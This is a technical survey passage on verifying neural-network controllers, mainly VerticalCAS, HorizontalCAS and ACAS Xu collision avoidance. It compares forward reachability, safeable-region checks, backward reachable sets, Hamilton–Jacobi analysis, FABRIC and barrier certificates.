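Julian and Kochenderfer trained nine VerticalCAS networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 units. They assumed that the intruder flies level and removed its vertical rate from the inputs. Their grid has 653,600 cells: 380 intervals for relative altitude (±3,000 ft), 43 for the ownship's climb rate (±2,500 ft/min) and 40 for τ, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The cells are narrowest near equal altitude, where over-approximation does the most harm. ReluVal took 5.54 CPU-hours to process 52.5 million queries about these cells, or about 0.4 milliseconds per query.

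An encounter may begin in any cell with the largest value of τ. Every second, the method also marks the cells at the top and bottom of the altitude range, because an intruder can arrive from above or below with less time left.

The pilot model has one adjustable number, δ. After an ordinary climb or descend advisory, the pilot accelerates in the advised direction at 12.2 ± δ ft/s². For strengthened advisories, 13.4 replaces 12.2. During "clear of conflict", the pilot may accelerate up or down at up to 3 + δ ft/s². An aircraft that already complies keeps its vertical rate.

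| δ (ft/s²) | Acceleration after an ordinary climb advisory (ft/s²) | Least vertical separation at τ = 0 (ft) | Least vertical separation once the marks settle (ft) | Proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 390 | 530 | Yes |
| 1 | 11.2 to 13.2 | 375 | 530 | Yes |
| 2 | 10.2 to 14.2 | 215 | 510 | Yes |
| 3 | 9.2 to 15.2 | 200 | 510 | Yes |
| 4 | 8.2 to 16.2 | 113 | 420 | Yes |
| 5 | 7.2 to 17.2 | 101 | 420 | Yes |
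| 6 | 6.2 to 18.2 | 12 | None reported | No |

The computation has to continue after τ reaches zero because the intruder may be flying in the same direction at the same speed, which would keep the aircraft close horizontally. With δ = 0, the marks stopped changing 29 seconds after τ reached zero, which proves separation for all time.

No pilot always accelerates at exactly 12.2 ft/s², so the result for δ = 5 is more useful than the one for δ = 0. The range for δ = 5 includes every acceleration that the designers assumed when they computed the score table, except during "clear of conflict", where the table's model allows 10.7 ft/s² and the proof only 8. The margin is also thin, since 101 ft is only one foot more than the limit for a near mid-air collision.

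Clavière and colleagues object that the method is "not totally sound" because it checks the aircraft only once per second. The grid covers climb rates up to about 42 ft/s, so if two consecutive checks both show at least 200 ft of vertical separation, the separation between them cannot fall below about 179 ft. The results up to δ = 3 therefore probably hold between checks too. For δ = 4 and δ = 5, the margins are 13 ft and 1 ft, smaller than this possible drop of about 21 ft, so a full proof would have to bound the aircraft's motion throughout each second.

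### A pilot who follows old advisories

All these results assume that the pilot responds at once. To model a delay of up to three seconds, Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot follow any advisory from the last three seconds. The method must then store, for each marked cell, which sequences of recent advisories can lead to it. With nine advisories, there are at most 729 sequences of three.

With this delay, the marks reach many collision cells even for δ = 0. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship and the network advises a descent. The pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb, so the ownship rises past the intruder's altitude. The intruder is now below, so the network switches its advisory to a climb, but the pilot has begun to descend. This can repeat until the aircraft collide.

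The remedy leaves the network unchanged. During flight, ACAS X can add penalties called *online costs* to the scores, and one of these can discourage repeated reversals. Julian and Kochenderfer modelled this penalty as a strict rule. The system counts its reversals, and if the network selects a second one, the system keeps the previous advisory. With this rule, no collision cell is marked at τ = 0.

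This pilot model covers every constant delay of up to three seconds. It also allows the pilot to switch back and forth between old and new advisories, so some of the collisions may require very erratic piloting. However, the published results do not combine the delay with looser accelerations. The intruder also always flies level, so the results do not show whether a manoeuvring intruder would sometimes make a second reversal necessary.

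### HorizontalCAS: a narrower guarantee

Turning is harder to bound than climbing because its equations contain sines and cosines, and the intruder's position is relative to an ownship that is itself rotating. When Julian and Kochenderfer described this position by range and bearing, the one-second bounds were loose, so they trained the networks to take the intruder's distances ahead of the ownship and to its side instead. The proof does not cover networks that take range and bearing as inputs.

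The grid has 74.1 million cells, with relative heading divided into one-degree steps. HorizontalCAS uses 40 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of the time to loss of vertical separation. The 14.8 billion ReluVal queries took 227 CPU-hours.

The ownship flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s. With δ = 0, the intruder flies straight, and the ownship turns at exactly 1.5 degrees per second after a weak advisory and 3.5 after a strong one. For strong turns, the score table's model uses 2 to 4 degrees per second with an average of 3, so the proof assumes a faster turn than the model's average. Under these conditions, the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 ft apart horizontally. The marks stopped changing 115 seconds after the loss of vertical separation.

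Although the distance is checked only at separate instants, the margin is large enough to rule out a near mid-air collision between checks. The aircraft cannot approach each other faster than 385 ft/s, so if they are at least 1,046 ft apart at two consecutive checks, the distance cannot fall below about 853 ft in between. A near mid-air collision requires them to come within 500 ft.

The proof allows little variation in the turn rates, because even a slight increase in δ causes collision cells to be marked as reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts, computed a new score table and trained new networks on it. These networks alert in a larger area around the ownship, so the pilot gets more alerts, but the proof succeeds for δ = 0.2 degrees per second. The guarantee still covers much less variation than the score table, which assumes the intruder can turn at up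 to 1 degree per second.

No proof succeeded when both aircraft flew at the same speed. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute this to overapproximation, which lets the computed intruder come closer than a real one could. Two aircraft flying in parallel at equal speed should keep the same relative position. But if the region computed from a cell extends even slightly into the next cell, the analysis marks the whole next cell as reachable, so the computed intruder can move steadily closer to the ownship. If the intruder really can turn and accelerate as well as the ownship, more precise bounds will not help, because the intruder can chase the ownship into a collision.

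Sensor error caused a different failure. Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the measured position to be wrong by up to 5 percent of the range, which is 500 ft at a distance of 10,000 ft. Each query then had to cover a larger area, and ReluVal took about a hundred times as long. In many cells, the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory was. The system could therefore keep reversing until the aircraft collided. Heavier penalties for reversals might solve this, but Julian and Kochenderfer did not test them with sensor error.

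They also examined how long the system can ignore an intruder, which matters if a second intruder forces the ownship to fly closer to the first. They removed a large circle around the ownship from the initial set, so that every encounter began outside it. A circle reaching 2,000 ft behind the ownship and 10,000 ft ahead was too small for a proof, but the proof succeeded when they extended the circle to 11,600 ft ahead. Within this larger circle, the networks' choices matter only for intruders that enter it while the system is working normally.

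### Judging decisions and judging outcomes

The safeable-region proof fails if the network gives a single advisory that doesn't pass the safeable test, even in a state that no encounter reaches. Reachability requires only that no path from a permitted start leads to a collision, so the network may give advisories that fail the safeable test.

Reachability therefore does not require the network to switch advisories exactly where two unsafeable regions meet. On a grid, the cells around that point have two possible advisories, and the method follows both. If the network resolves encounters earlier, the method never marks these cells as reachable. If it does mark them, reachability is the stricter check, because it also counts states where no advisory can help, which the region check leaves out.

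Ignoring unvisited states makes a proof easier, but it also makes the guarantee depend on the initial set. A sensor may not detect an intruder until it is already close, and the VerticalCAS proof does not cover such an encounter unless its first state is among those marked. A network that passed the region check would be safe from every state with a safeable advisory, however the aircraft got there.

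Unvisited states can still take up computing time. Clavière and colleagues criticise the grid method for exploring the whole state space. The algorithm strictly needs A(c) only for marked cells, but Julian and Kochenderfer computed it for every cell. Genin takes a middle course, using reachability to help find the critical states and checking the network only in those states.

The two approaches also require different manual work. Someone has to derive a safeable region from the whole future of an encounter, and Julian and colleagues also had to straighten its boundaries for Reluplex. For reachability, an engineer only has to bound one second of motion, which is why Julian and Kochenderfer could move from climbs to turns without a theory of safeable turns.

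However, the grid's designer has to guess where small cells are worth the extra computation, and Julian and Kochenderfer left an automatic method to future work. The number of cells also grows quickly with each new variable. If HorizontalCAS divided each aircraft's speed into ten intervals instead of fixing it at one value, the grid would be a hundred times larger. If each query still took the same time, the 227 CPU-hours would become more than two and a half years on one processor.

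A reachability tool cannot easily do the region check either. Teuber and colleagues tried to use one, NNV, to show that their cruise control network always keeps the car in the set of states where full braking can still prevent a crash. NNV could not represent the set's curved edge, so the set had to be approximated. A slightly larger set makes a proof impossible because it includes states from which a crash is certain, and a slightly smaller one omits the states near the edge, where the network is most likely to fail. With one choice of settings, NNV "verified" part of the state space for the original network, even though that network had known counterexamples there.

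### Delay, sensor error, failures and retraining

Pilot delay shifts every boundary in the safeable-region check, and Julian and colleagues left it to future work. In the grid method, a delay only changes which advisories the pilot may follow, so the equations stay the same. The grid method can also test a rule that depends on the history of the encounter, such as the limit on reversals. The safeable-region check uses only the present state and advisory, so it would need a larger state to account for such a rule.

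Sensor error makes both checks harder. For the region check, an advisory would have to be safeable for every true state that fits the measurement. In the earlier example with only a climb and a descent, both advisories are safe over a 23 ft range of heights when 7 seconds remain. If the measured height can be wrong by 12 ft in either direction, no switching height works for every possible true height. Reachability might still succeed if the network avoids such situations, but each query covers a larger area and returns more advisories, as in the test of HorizontalCAS.

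When the region check fails, it gives the engineer a specific state and advisory to examine, which may turn out to be harmless. A failure of the grid method instead produces a chain of cells that leads to a collision. Possibly no real flight would follow that chain, but it can reveal a pattern over time, such as the repeated reversals, that a single state does not show.

A failed proof can also be partly useful. Clavière and colleagues applied their reachability method to the prototype ACAS Xu networks with both aircraft at the same altitude. They divided the initial states into 198,764 boxes and split any box for which the proof failed. After 12 days, they had proved safety for 90.3 percent of the initial states. The share was about 75 percent for intruders approaching from the front left or front right, compared with 85 to 100 percent from other directions. An engineer could collect more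 training data for those two directions, or switch to a more robust controller when an encounter begins in an unproved state. The method cannot identify which of the unproved states are dangerous. Bak and Tran later found real collisions in the same family of networks by searching backwards.

After retraining, both approaches have to examine the network again. The safeable regions stay the same, but Reluplex would have to repeat all its queries. The grid method needs new sets A(c).

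If the pilot model changes instead, the grid method requires less rework. The sets A(c) depend only on the network, so Julian and Kochenderfer could try seven values of δ without new queries. In the safeable-region check, a change in acceleration limits moves the boundaries of the regions, so the network has to be verified again. In VerSAILLE, a new model of the plant or pilot may also require a new proof in KeYmaera X, but retraining the network does not.

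### Thousands of counterexamples and a proof

The region check by Julian and colleagues and the proof by Julian and Kochenderfer both date from 2019 and seem to contradict each other. Teuber and colleagues later described these results as a proof and a refutation, in special cases, of one VerticalCAS implementation. The two studies actually examined different networks under different assumptions:

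| | Safeable-region check | Reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of each network | 6 of 45 units | 5 of 25 units |
| Intruder's vertical rate | An input to the networks | Not an input, always zero |
| Pilot's acceleration after an advisory | At least 8 ft/s², or 10.7 if strengthened | 12.2 ft/s², or 13.4 if strengthened, each give or take δ |
| Once the pilot complies | May change the rate within the advised range | Keeps the present rate |
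| Ownship's climb or descent rate | Up to 6,000 ft/min | Up to 2,500 ft/min |
| Relative altitude | Up to 8,000 ft | Up to 3,000 ft |
| States that can cause a failure | All with a safeable advisory | Only those in marked cells |
| Network verifier | Reluplex | ReluVal |
| Result | 3,957 counterexamples in 42,032 queries | Safe for δ up to 5 ft/s² |

These differences are large enough to affect the outcome. Suppose the ownship is descending at 1,500 ft/min and receives an advisory to climb at that rate. If it accelerates upward at 8 ft/s², it ends up about 155 ft lower than if it had been climbing at that rate from the start. At 12.2 ft/s², it ends up about 102 ft lower. The 53 ft difference is more than half the vertical limit for a near mid-air collision.

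Acceleration cannot be the whole explanation. In their earlier study, Julian and Kochenderfer assumed accelerations between g/4 and g/3, close to the minimum values in the region check, and still proved a set of smaller VerticalCAS networks safe against a level intruder. That proof failed when they let the pilot accelerate at up to g/2, or 16.1 ft/s². The later networks passed with accelerations up to 17.2 ft/s² after ordinary advisories. The networks, the grid and the pilot model all changed between the two studies, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

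Teuber and colleagues found unsafe advisories in six of the eight networks they tested even when the intruder flew level, so the intruder's vertical motion does not fully explain the counterexamples either. However, an encounter from a normal start may never reach some of the states where these advisories occur.

The name "VerticalCAS" refers to more than one system. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the networks take the intruder's vertical rate as an input. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) sets this rate to zero, in line with earlier work in which only the ownship avoids the collision.

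A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same nine trained networks, with the same rules about which advisory may follow another and what happens in the last six seconds. Both would also use the same intruder behaviour, pilot delay, ranges of altitude and climb rate, and smallest and largest acceleration under every advisory, including "clear of conflict". Because the region check covers every state with a safeable advisory, reachability should run twice, once from the usual starting states and once from all the states the region check covers.

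The engineer could then find the grid cell that contains each counterexample from the region check. If the run from the usual starts did not mark that cell, no normal encounter reaches that state. If it did, the engineer can start another run from that cell alone. If this run never reaches a collision cell, the network's advisory was safe, and the region check rejected it only because the check is conservative. If the run does reach one, the engineer can simulate encounters from the starting cell to look for a real collision.

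## Backward reachable sets

A backward analysis starts from the unsafe set U and collects the states that lead into it, going back one control period at a time:

P(0) = U

P(k+1) = { x : f(x, π(x), d) is in P(k) for some d in D }

The system is safe up to the horizon N exactly when none of the sets P(0), …, P(N) contains a permitted start. As in forward analysis, an over-approximation is enough for a safety proof. The computation does not use the permitted starts, so an engineer can change them and check the new ones against the same backward sets.

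### Two sets with one name

Some papers use "backward reachable" for the states from which one particular controller reaches the unsafe set, as in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026). Others use it for the *inescapable set*, the states from which no control could avoid the unsafe set, as in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025). *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) also defines a much larger set, which contains every state from which at least one permitted control leads to the unsafe set.

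Suppose the following car in the cruise control example is closing on the car ahead at 10 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s², but its controller never brakes harder than 4 m/s². The gap shrinks by 10 metres before full braking stops the cars from closing, and by 12.5 metres with this controller.

| Set | Gaps that belong to it |
|---|---|
| Inescapable set: every permitted control ends in a crash | 10 m or less |
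| Backward reachable set of this controller | 12.5 m or less |
| States from which some permitted control causes a crash | Any gap, since the car can accelerate |

This controller crashes from a gap of 11 metres, although a better one would not. From 9 metres, no retraining could prevent a crash. A safety proof for this controller needs the controller's own backward reachable set. The inescapable set is too small because it leaves out the 11-metre gap, and the set in the last row would rule out every starting state.

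When a system is subject to disturbances, a state is dangerous if at least one sequence of disturbances leads from it into U. A safety analysis therefore has to over-approximate the set of states that *may* reach U. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the analysis has to under-approximate the set of states that *must* reach it, whatever the disturbances.

### The largest keepable set

The *keepable set* is the complement of the inescapable set. It is the largest set of states from which a controller can keep the system out of U under all permitted disturbances.

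A sound safeable region lies inside the keepable set. In the aircraft model, the advisory is the control, and the pilot's choice among compliant responses is a disturbance. If a state passes a sound safeable test, some sequence of advisories prevents a collision for every compliant response, so the state is not inescapable.

This argument holds only if both sets are based on the same assumptions about motion, advisories and pilot behaviour. For example, a state that is safeable under Cleaveland and colleagues' definition could still be inescapable for ACAS X, which has fewer available advisories.

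The safeable region may be smaller than the keepable set. The test by Jeannin and colleagues, for example, rejects some encounters that ACAS X could resolve by choosing the follow-up advisory later. The cruise control condition p ≥ v² / (2B) also rejects some keepable states, because squaring v removes its sign. It rejects a car that is 5 metres behind another and falling back at 10 m/s, even though the distance between them is growing.

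If engineers knew the exact keepable set, they could use it in place of a safeable region. A counterexample would then be an advisory after which some disturbance leads to a state from which no later advisory can ensure safety. The encounter might never reach that state, but the advisory would still be a real mistake.

### Working backward through a network

A neural network generally has no inverse, because infinitely many inputs can produce the same output. In the earlier one-variable example, the controller u = −0.5 · ReLU(x) outputs zero for every x of zero or less. Rober and colleagues point out that a layer's weight matrix may also send different inputs to the same output, in which case the matrix can't be inverted.

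Most methods therefore leave the network running forward. They treat the earlier state as an unknown and use a solver to find the values that the closed loop sends into the target. *Mixed-integer linear programming* minimises or maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some unknowns restricted to whole numbers. Suppose a rectified linear unit has input z between a and b, with a negative and b positive. If r is its output and s is a switch that can be 0 or 1, four constraints describe the unit exactly:

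r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ b · s, r ≤ z − a(1 − s)

With s = 1 the constraints force r = z, and with s = 0 they force r = 0.

In the one-variable example, states below zero are unsafe. If the switch is 1, the state is zero or more and the next state is 0.5x, which is not negative. If the switch is 0, the state is zero or less and does not change. So only states already in the unsafe set lead into it. One backward step therefore proves that the system stays safe forever from any starting state of zero or more, whereas the forward computation from [1, 2] never reached a fixed point.

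For larger systems, Rober and colleagues compute each backward step in three stages:

1. Ignore the network and use the limits on the control to find a box containing every state from which some control leads to the target.
2. Describe the network over this box.
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each state variable among the states that the described system can send into the target. These values give a smaller box, which is the target for the next step.

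Step 2 needs the box because a unit's bounds a and b depend on the range of inputs. The engineer must also specify an operating region, since the target alone does not rule out unrealistic earlier states, such as a vehicle approaching from far away at enormous speed. For linear plants, Rober and colleagues replace the network with linear bounds from CROWN, which is faster but adds excess to the computed set. For nonlinear plants, they encode the network exactly and bound the plant equations above and below with piecewise-linear functions.

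One test of the method used a robot that has to pass an obstacle. The starting positions lie on both sides of a centre line, so some trajectories pass above the obstacle and others below. A forward tool that used one convex set per step could not prove safety, because its sets also covered the space between the two groups of trajectories, where the obstacle is. The backward sets stayed close to the obstacle and did not touch the starting positions, so the proof succeeded. The backward analysis took 2 seconds, compared with half a second for the failed forward analysis. Splitting the set of starting positions could help the forward tool, but the split would have to follow the network's decision boundary exactly.

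In a nonlinear version of the test, the network output a heading between 0 and 360 degrees. The backward sets extended further than expected on the far side of the obstacle. The headings were close to 0 degrees on one side of the centre line and close to 360 on the other, which are almost the same direction. But a ReLU network's output is continuous, so in a strip between the two sides it has to pass through 180 degrees, which sends the robot back into the obstacle. The robot started on the other side of the obstacle, so the proof for nine steps still succeeded. If the designers had measured headings from −180 to 180 degrees, the dangerous strip would have been on the side where the robot starts.

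Rober and colleagues also verified a quadrotor model with six state variables. Their improvements cut the time from 3,796 to 28 seconds, mostly by splitting boxes only where random samples suggested they were too large. The first backward set lay inside the unsafe set, so, as in the one-variable example, the model can never enter the unsafe set from outside. However, the unsafe set included only speeds up to 1 in each direction, and the model advances in one-second steps.

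### Hybrid zonotopes

The boxes in these methods can contain many states that never reach the target. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, avoid this excess for linear plants with ReLU controllers. A hybrid zonotope has the form

x = c + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ + s₁h₁ + … + sₙhₙ

Each β can take any value between −1 and 1, each s is either −1 or 1, and the factors must satisfy linear equations. Every choice of values for the s factors gives one convex piece, so a set with n of these factors can have up to 2ⁿ pieces.

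Zhang and colleagues use a hybrid zonotope to store the *graph* of the network, which is the set of all pairs (x, u) with u = π(x). The graph of one rectified linear unit consists of two line segments, so one binary factor is enough to describe it. To compute the backward reachable set, they keep the pairs whose next state Ax + Bu is in the target set and then discard u. This gives the exact set without inverting the network.

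A backward reachable set can have far fewer pieces than the theoretical limit. For a pendulum model with 12 units, the set five steps back had 60 binary factors, which allow about 10¹⁸ combinations, but only 31 combinations satisfied the equations. The tool computed 50 steps in 0.9 seconds, compared with 70 seconds for an earlier exact method.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues proved a system safe for five steps after two box-based methods had raised a false alarm. Constructing the sets took 0.007 seconds, but checking whether they contained a permitted starting state took 0.56 seconds. This check is a mixed-integer problem with a binary variable for every unit at every step, so it can become very slow for large networks or long horizons.

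For nonlinear plants and other activation functions, *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023) gives over-approximations and a way to refine them. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* generally favours forward analysis for safety proofs, because the initial set is usually much smaller than the operating region backward analysis must cover. If a proof fails, exact backward sets can show which initial states lead to a violation.

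### Searching backward from a collision

For the 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks, Bak and Tran added a step that rounds the state before a network runs. It divides relative position, heading and the two speeds into cells and gives the network one representative state for each cell. The network then gives the same advisory throughout a cell, so running it once per cell finds every advisory it can give. This works for any network architecture. The rounding affects only the controller's input, so the aircraft still move from their exact positions.

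For one second, the ownship turns at a constant rate and the intruder flies straight. This motion is an invertible linear map on positions and velocity components, so applying its inverse to a star set gives exactly the states one second earlier.

The search starts from every possible collision. With cells of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, Bak and Tran divided the unsafe set into 1,267,200 pieces. They treated each piece as follows:

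1. Undo one second of flight under the advisory in force.
2. List the cells that the resulting set touches.
3. For each of the five possible previous advisories, run the corresponding network on these cells. Keep the cells for which it gives the advisory from step 1.
4. If a kept cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, the limit of the system's range, report a path from a permitted start to a collision. Otherwise, repeat the procedure from the kept cells until none remain.

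A path found this way ends in a collision in the rounded system, but not necessarily in the original one. Bak and Tran therefore picked a starting state from the middle of the set they had found and ran the simulation from there with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft still collided, the counterexample was genuine. If not, they halved one of the cell sizes and searched again.

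This process provably ends with either a safety proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one. If all the starting states in a small ball receive the same advisories and end in a collision, the ball's final states fill a small region of the unsafe set. Once the pieces are fine enough, one of them fits inside that region, and every starting state traced back from that piece leads to a real collision.

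The first search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replays with the original networks confirmed collisions. The collisions occurred even under ideal assumptions about the sensors, the pilot and the intruder. In one case, the ownship was already moving away from the path of an intruder approaching from behind, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

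Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for a fast ownship. The proof succeeded for speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, taking 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. For speeds of 950 to 1,000 ft/s, they found a collision in the original system, with the ownship flying at 964 ft/s.

A similar proof at the fixed speeds of HorizontalCAS took 61 seconds, while Julian and Kochenderfer's proof took 227 CPU-hours. But the proofs concern different networks, and Julian and Kochenderfer did not round the state.

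| Result | Controller | Ownship speed | Intruder speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Original prototype networks | 100–1,200 ft/s | 0–1,200 ft/s |
| Safety proof in 32 minutes | Prototype networks with rounding to 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5 degrees | 1,000–1,200 ft/s | 0–1,200 ft/s |
| Safety proof in 61 seconds | Prototype networks with rounding to 250 ft and 1.5 degrees | 200 ft/s | 185 ft/s |

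The safety proofs do not apply to the original networks, but they would apply to a controller that rounded its inputs in the same way. Bak and Tran expect such rounding to reduce performance only slightly.

Both proofs check for collisions only once per second, and in the 32-minute proof the aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 ft/s, fast enough to cross the collision circle between checks. A check would often catch the same near miss if the aircraft started slightly earlier or later, but the proof does not guarantee this.

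Bak and Tran also compared their search with random simulation. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 with the aircraft approaching the same altitude. The starts were spread evenly over the operating range, so the results do not estimate the collision rate in real traffic.

| | Same altitude | Approaching the same altitude |
|---|---|---|
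| Average collisions per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in a simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a reported collision from the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

At 0.07 collisions per batch, an engineer would need about 21 million simulations to expect one collision between aircraft approaching the same altitude. Even 150 million simulations of each kind produced none of the collisions at high ownship speeds.

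The search does not directly show whether a better controller could have prevented a collision, but a rough calculation suggests that one could have. In the simulated collisions at the same altitude, the average speeds were 133 ft/s for the ownship and 998 ft/s for the intruder. At these speeds, the intruder needs at least 54 seconds to arrive from the edge of the system's range. The ownship flies about 7,000 ft in that time, which is more than enough to leave the 1,000 ft wide track of an intruder flying straight. The collisions are therefore due to the advisories rather than to inescapable starting states.

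### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

A general way to find the inescapable set is *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which Lin and colleagues apply to controllers that have only an estimate of the state. It begins with a function l(x) that is positive outside the unsafe set and zero or negative inside it, such as the distance to the edge of the set. The *value function* V(x, t) is the smallest l that occurs between time t and the horizon T if the control tries to make this minimum as large as possible and the disturbance tries to make it as small as possible:

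V(x, t) = max over u, min over d, of the smallest l(x(τ)) for τ between t and T

A state is inescapable if V is zero or negative, and keepable if V is positive.

The equation for V follows from a short time step Δ. Let g(x, u, d) be the rate at which the state changes. The most dangerous moment is either now or later, so V is approximately the smaller of two numbers:

V(x, t) ≈ min( l(x), max over u, min over d, of V(x + g(x, u, d)Δ, t + Δ) )

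As Δ shrinks to zero, this becomes

min( ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d, of ∇V · g(x, u, d), l(x) − V ) = 0

with V(x, T) = l(x). The gradient ∇V describes how V changes with each state variable, so ∇V · g is the rate at which the motion changes V. The computation starts at the horizon, where V equals l, and works backward in time.

For cruise control, l can be the gap p. If the horizon is long enough for braking to finish, the solution is

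V = p − v² / (2B) while the cars are closing, and V = p otherwise

With a gap of 25 metres, a closing speed of 10 m/s and braking at up to 5 m/s², the braking distance is 10 metres. V, the smallest gap that occurs under the best possible controller, is therefore 25 − 10 = 15 metres. Full braking keeps V constant, because the gap and the remaining braking distance shrink by the same amount. Weaker braking reduces V. If the car in front may also brake at up to 2 m/s², the following car can only reduce the closing speed at 3 m/s² in the worst case, and V falls to 8.3 metres.

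The value function also provides a safe controller, which chooses the control that gives the maximum in the equation. Lin and colleagues note that this controller needs to act only at the boundary of the inescapable set to keep the system safe. Until the system reaches that boundary, a learned controller can choose any permitted action. To test one fixed controller, an engineer replaces the maximum over u with that controller's action π(x), and the equation then gives its backward reachable set.

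The usual numerical method stores V on a grid over the state space, which becomes impractical with many variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables require 10,000 points and six require a trillion, or about 8 TB at 8 bytes per point. The 12-variable quadrotor from ARCH-COMP would require 10²⁴ points. The grid solution is also approximate, so a strict proof needs a bound on its error near V = 0.

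A neural network can store an approximation of V without a grid. Training adjusts the network until the equation nearly holds at many sampled states. This makes larger systems feasible, but the sign of the network's output no longer guarantees that a state is classified correctly. Small errors in the equation can add up over the horizon, and training does not bound them between the samples. If the true value is −0.5 metres and the network gives 0.5, it classifies a state as keepable even though the system cannot avoid the unsafe set from there.

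Proving that the network's value is off by at most 1 metre would restore the guarantee wherever that value exceeds 1 metre. Random tests can estimate how often the network is wrong, but they cannot rule out an error at a particular state.

### FABRIC: meeting in the middle

FABRIC divides the horizon between forward and backward analysis. For a safety proof, it computes F forward steps from the initial set and B backward steps from the unsafe set. The system is safe for F + B steps if two conditions hold:

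- None of the forward sets overlaps the unsafe set.
- The last forward set overlaps neither the unsafe set nor any of the backward sets.

The first condition covers the first F steps. The second ensures that no state the system can occupy at step F leads to the unsafe set in the remaining B steps. Both the forward and backward sets can be over-approximations. A proof that the system reaches a goal instead requires the last forward set to lie inside an under-approximation of the states guaranteed to reach that goal.

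FABRIC computes the backward sets by solving mixed-integer programs for the network and the plant. The first program covers the whole operating region, so the resulting box is loose. FABRIC then uses that box as a new, smaller region and repeats the calculation until the box hardly shrinks. This repetition removes the need for known limits on the control.

Akinwande and colleagues compared these backward sets with those from Rober and colleagues' nonlinear method. The older method's sets had more than 40 times the volume for a unicycle and more than 2,900 times the volume for attitude control, and they took longer to compute. They were larger partly because of timeouts, which left the older method with looser bounds.

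The next table gives the running times for three benchmarks, each with three network sizes. One forward run covers both safety and reaching the goal, whereas FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| Benchmark | Forward and backward steps in FABRIC | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, safety only | FABRIC, safety and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 15 + 5 | 2–3 s | 6–9 s | 17–26 s |
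| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158–2,928 s | 260–409 s | 521–793 s |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 5,823–7,223 s | 3,459–4,182 s | 10,808–14,841 s |

When proving only safety, FABRIC was 4 to 7 times faster on the unicycle and about 1.7 times faster on attitude control. On the cart, the backward analysis took more time than it saved. For attitude control, FABRIC took about twice as long as forward analysis when it had to prove both properties, because under-approximating the states that must reach the goal takes a lot of computation in six dimensions.

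Akinwande and colleagues set the number of backward steps by hand and kept it small, because a backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one. They left choosing the number automatically to future work. These proofs, too, cover only the discrete-time models.

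## Invariant sets and barrier certificates

FABRIC's guarantee ends after a fixed number of steps. An invariant set C, which the closed loop never leaves once inside, removes this limit. C proves safety if it meets three conditions:

- C contains the whole initial set I.
- C contains no state of the unsafe set U.
- For every state x in C and every permitted disturbance d, the next state f(x, π(x), d) is also in C.

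By induction, the system then never reaches U. The proof covers unlimited time, although the last condition concerns only a single step.

A forward computation that reaches a fixed point has found an invariant set. The methods below instead start with a guess at C and then check it. Everything outside U is usually too large a guess, because it includes states from which the system cannot avoid entering U. C may contain states that the system never visits, as long as they also lead only to states in C.

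### From a set to a function

A *barrier certificate* describes C by a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside C and negative outside. In discrete time, the three conditions become

h(x) ≥ 0 for every x in I

h(x) < 0 for every x in U

h(f(x, π(x), d)) ≥ 0 for every x with h(x) ≥ 0 and every d in D

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses the opposite sign and also gives a more permissive version, in which the system may leave C only before it has spent K consecutive steps there. A separate check covers the first K steps from every starting state.

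In continuous time there is no next step, so the last condition concerns the rate at which h changes. If F(x) is the velocity of the state under the controller, this rate is ∇h(x) · F(x). It must not be negative on the boundary of C, where h is zero, or the state would leave. Many methods require more, namely

∇h(x) · F(x) ≥ −α h(x) for every x with h(x) ≥ 0

for some positive number α. Deep inside C, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero at the boundary. At time t, h is therefore at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt), which is never negative. If the plant is subject to disturbances, the inequality must hold for each permitted one.

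### A worked example: keeping a car in its lane

Let x be a car's sideways distance from the centre of its lane, in metres, and y its sideways speed, in metres per second. The controller accelerates the car sideways by −x − y, so

x′ = y and y′ = −x − y

The car starts with x and y between −0.5 and 0.5, and it is unsafe if x is above 1 or below −1. A simple candidate is h = 1 − x² − y², which makes C a disc of radius 1. In the initial set, x² + y² is at most 0.5, so h is positive. In the unsafe set, x² is more than 1, so h is negative. The rate of change is

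h′ = −2xy − 2y(−x − y) = 2y²

This is never negative, so the car stays in its lane forever. The proof does not involve computing a single trajectory.

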